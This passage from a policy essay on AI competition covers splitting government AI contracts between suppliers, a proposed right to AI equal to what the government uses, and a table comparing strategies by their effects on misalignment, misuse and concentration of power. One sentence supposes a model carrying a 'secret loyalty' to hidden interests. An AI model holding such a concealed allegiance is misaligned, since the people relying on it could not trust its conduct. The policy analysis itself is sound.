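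Governments can also make second place more attractive by splitting contracts between suppliers. Suppose two companies compete for AI contracts worth $10 billion, and extra testing would cut one company's chance of finishing first from 50 to 20 per cent. If the winner takes everything, the testing costs that company an expected $3 billion. If the winner gets 60 per cent of the work and the other company gets 40, the expected cost falls to $0.6 billion. Splitting the work would also keep a second supplier in business, and a government could require both companies to pass the same safety tests before it pays either.

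The extra supplier costs money, because the government has to connect and secure two sets of systems. It also adds little protection against a secret loyalty unless the two suppliers use models from different developers, and the Pentagon has fewer developers to choose from because it excluded Anthropic. Purchasing rules keep the government from depending on one company, but they don't stop it from abusing AI that every supplier is willing to sell. One of Amodei's proposals would address that problem by giving anyone facing legal or regulatory action by the government a right to AI at least as capable as the AI the government uses against them. An opposition party or newspaper under investigation could then defend itself on more equal terms, if courts enforced the right.

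### The strategies compared

The entries in this table are judgements about the direction of each effect, and they assume that the strategy works roughly as its supporters intend. Nobody has measured these effects.

| Strategy | Main change in competition | Misalignment risk | Misuse risk | Concentration of power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified slowdown at equal speed | Slower pace, same order | Lowers | Probably lowers | Lowers if the law limits the enforcer, otherwise unclear |
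| Gradually rising ceiling on capability | Slower pace, smaller gaps | Lowers unless the ceiling ends suddenly | Unclear | Lowers, with the same condition |
| Research continues, companies withhold releases | Larger hidden leads | Little change | Lowers for a time | Raises |
| Threatened sabotage between states | Smaller reward for seeking dominance | Unclear | Little change | Lowers between states, little change at home |
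| Leading coalition of democracies | Larger gap between members and outsiders | Lowers only if members use the lead to slow down | Probably lowers | Lowers within member states, raises worldwide |
| Verified restraint between states | Slower pace, less enmity | Lowers | Probably lowers | Lowers between states, little change at home |
| Defensive technology first | Lower decisiveness | Slightly lowers | Lowers | Probably lowers |
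| Government purchasing from several suppliers | More actors, smaller reward for being first | Unclear | Little change | Lowers for companies, little change for governments |
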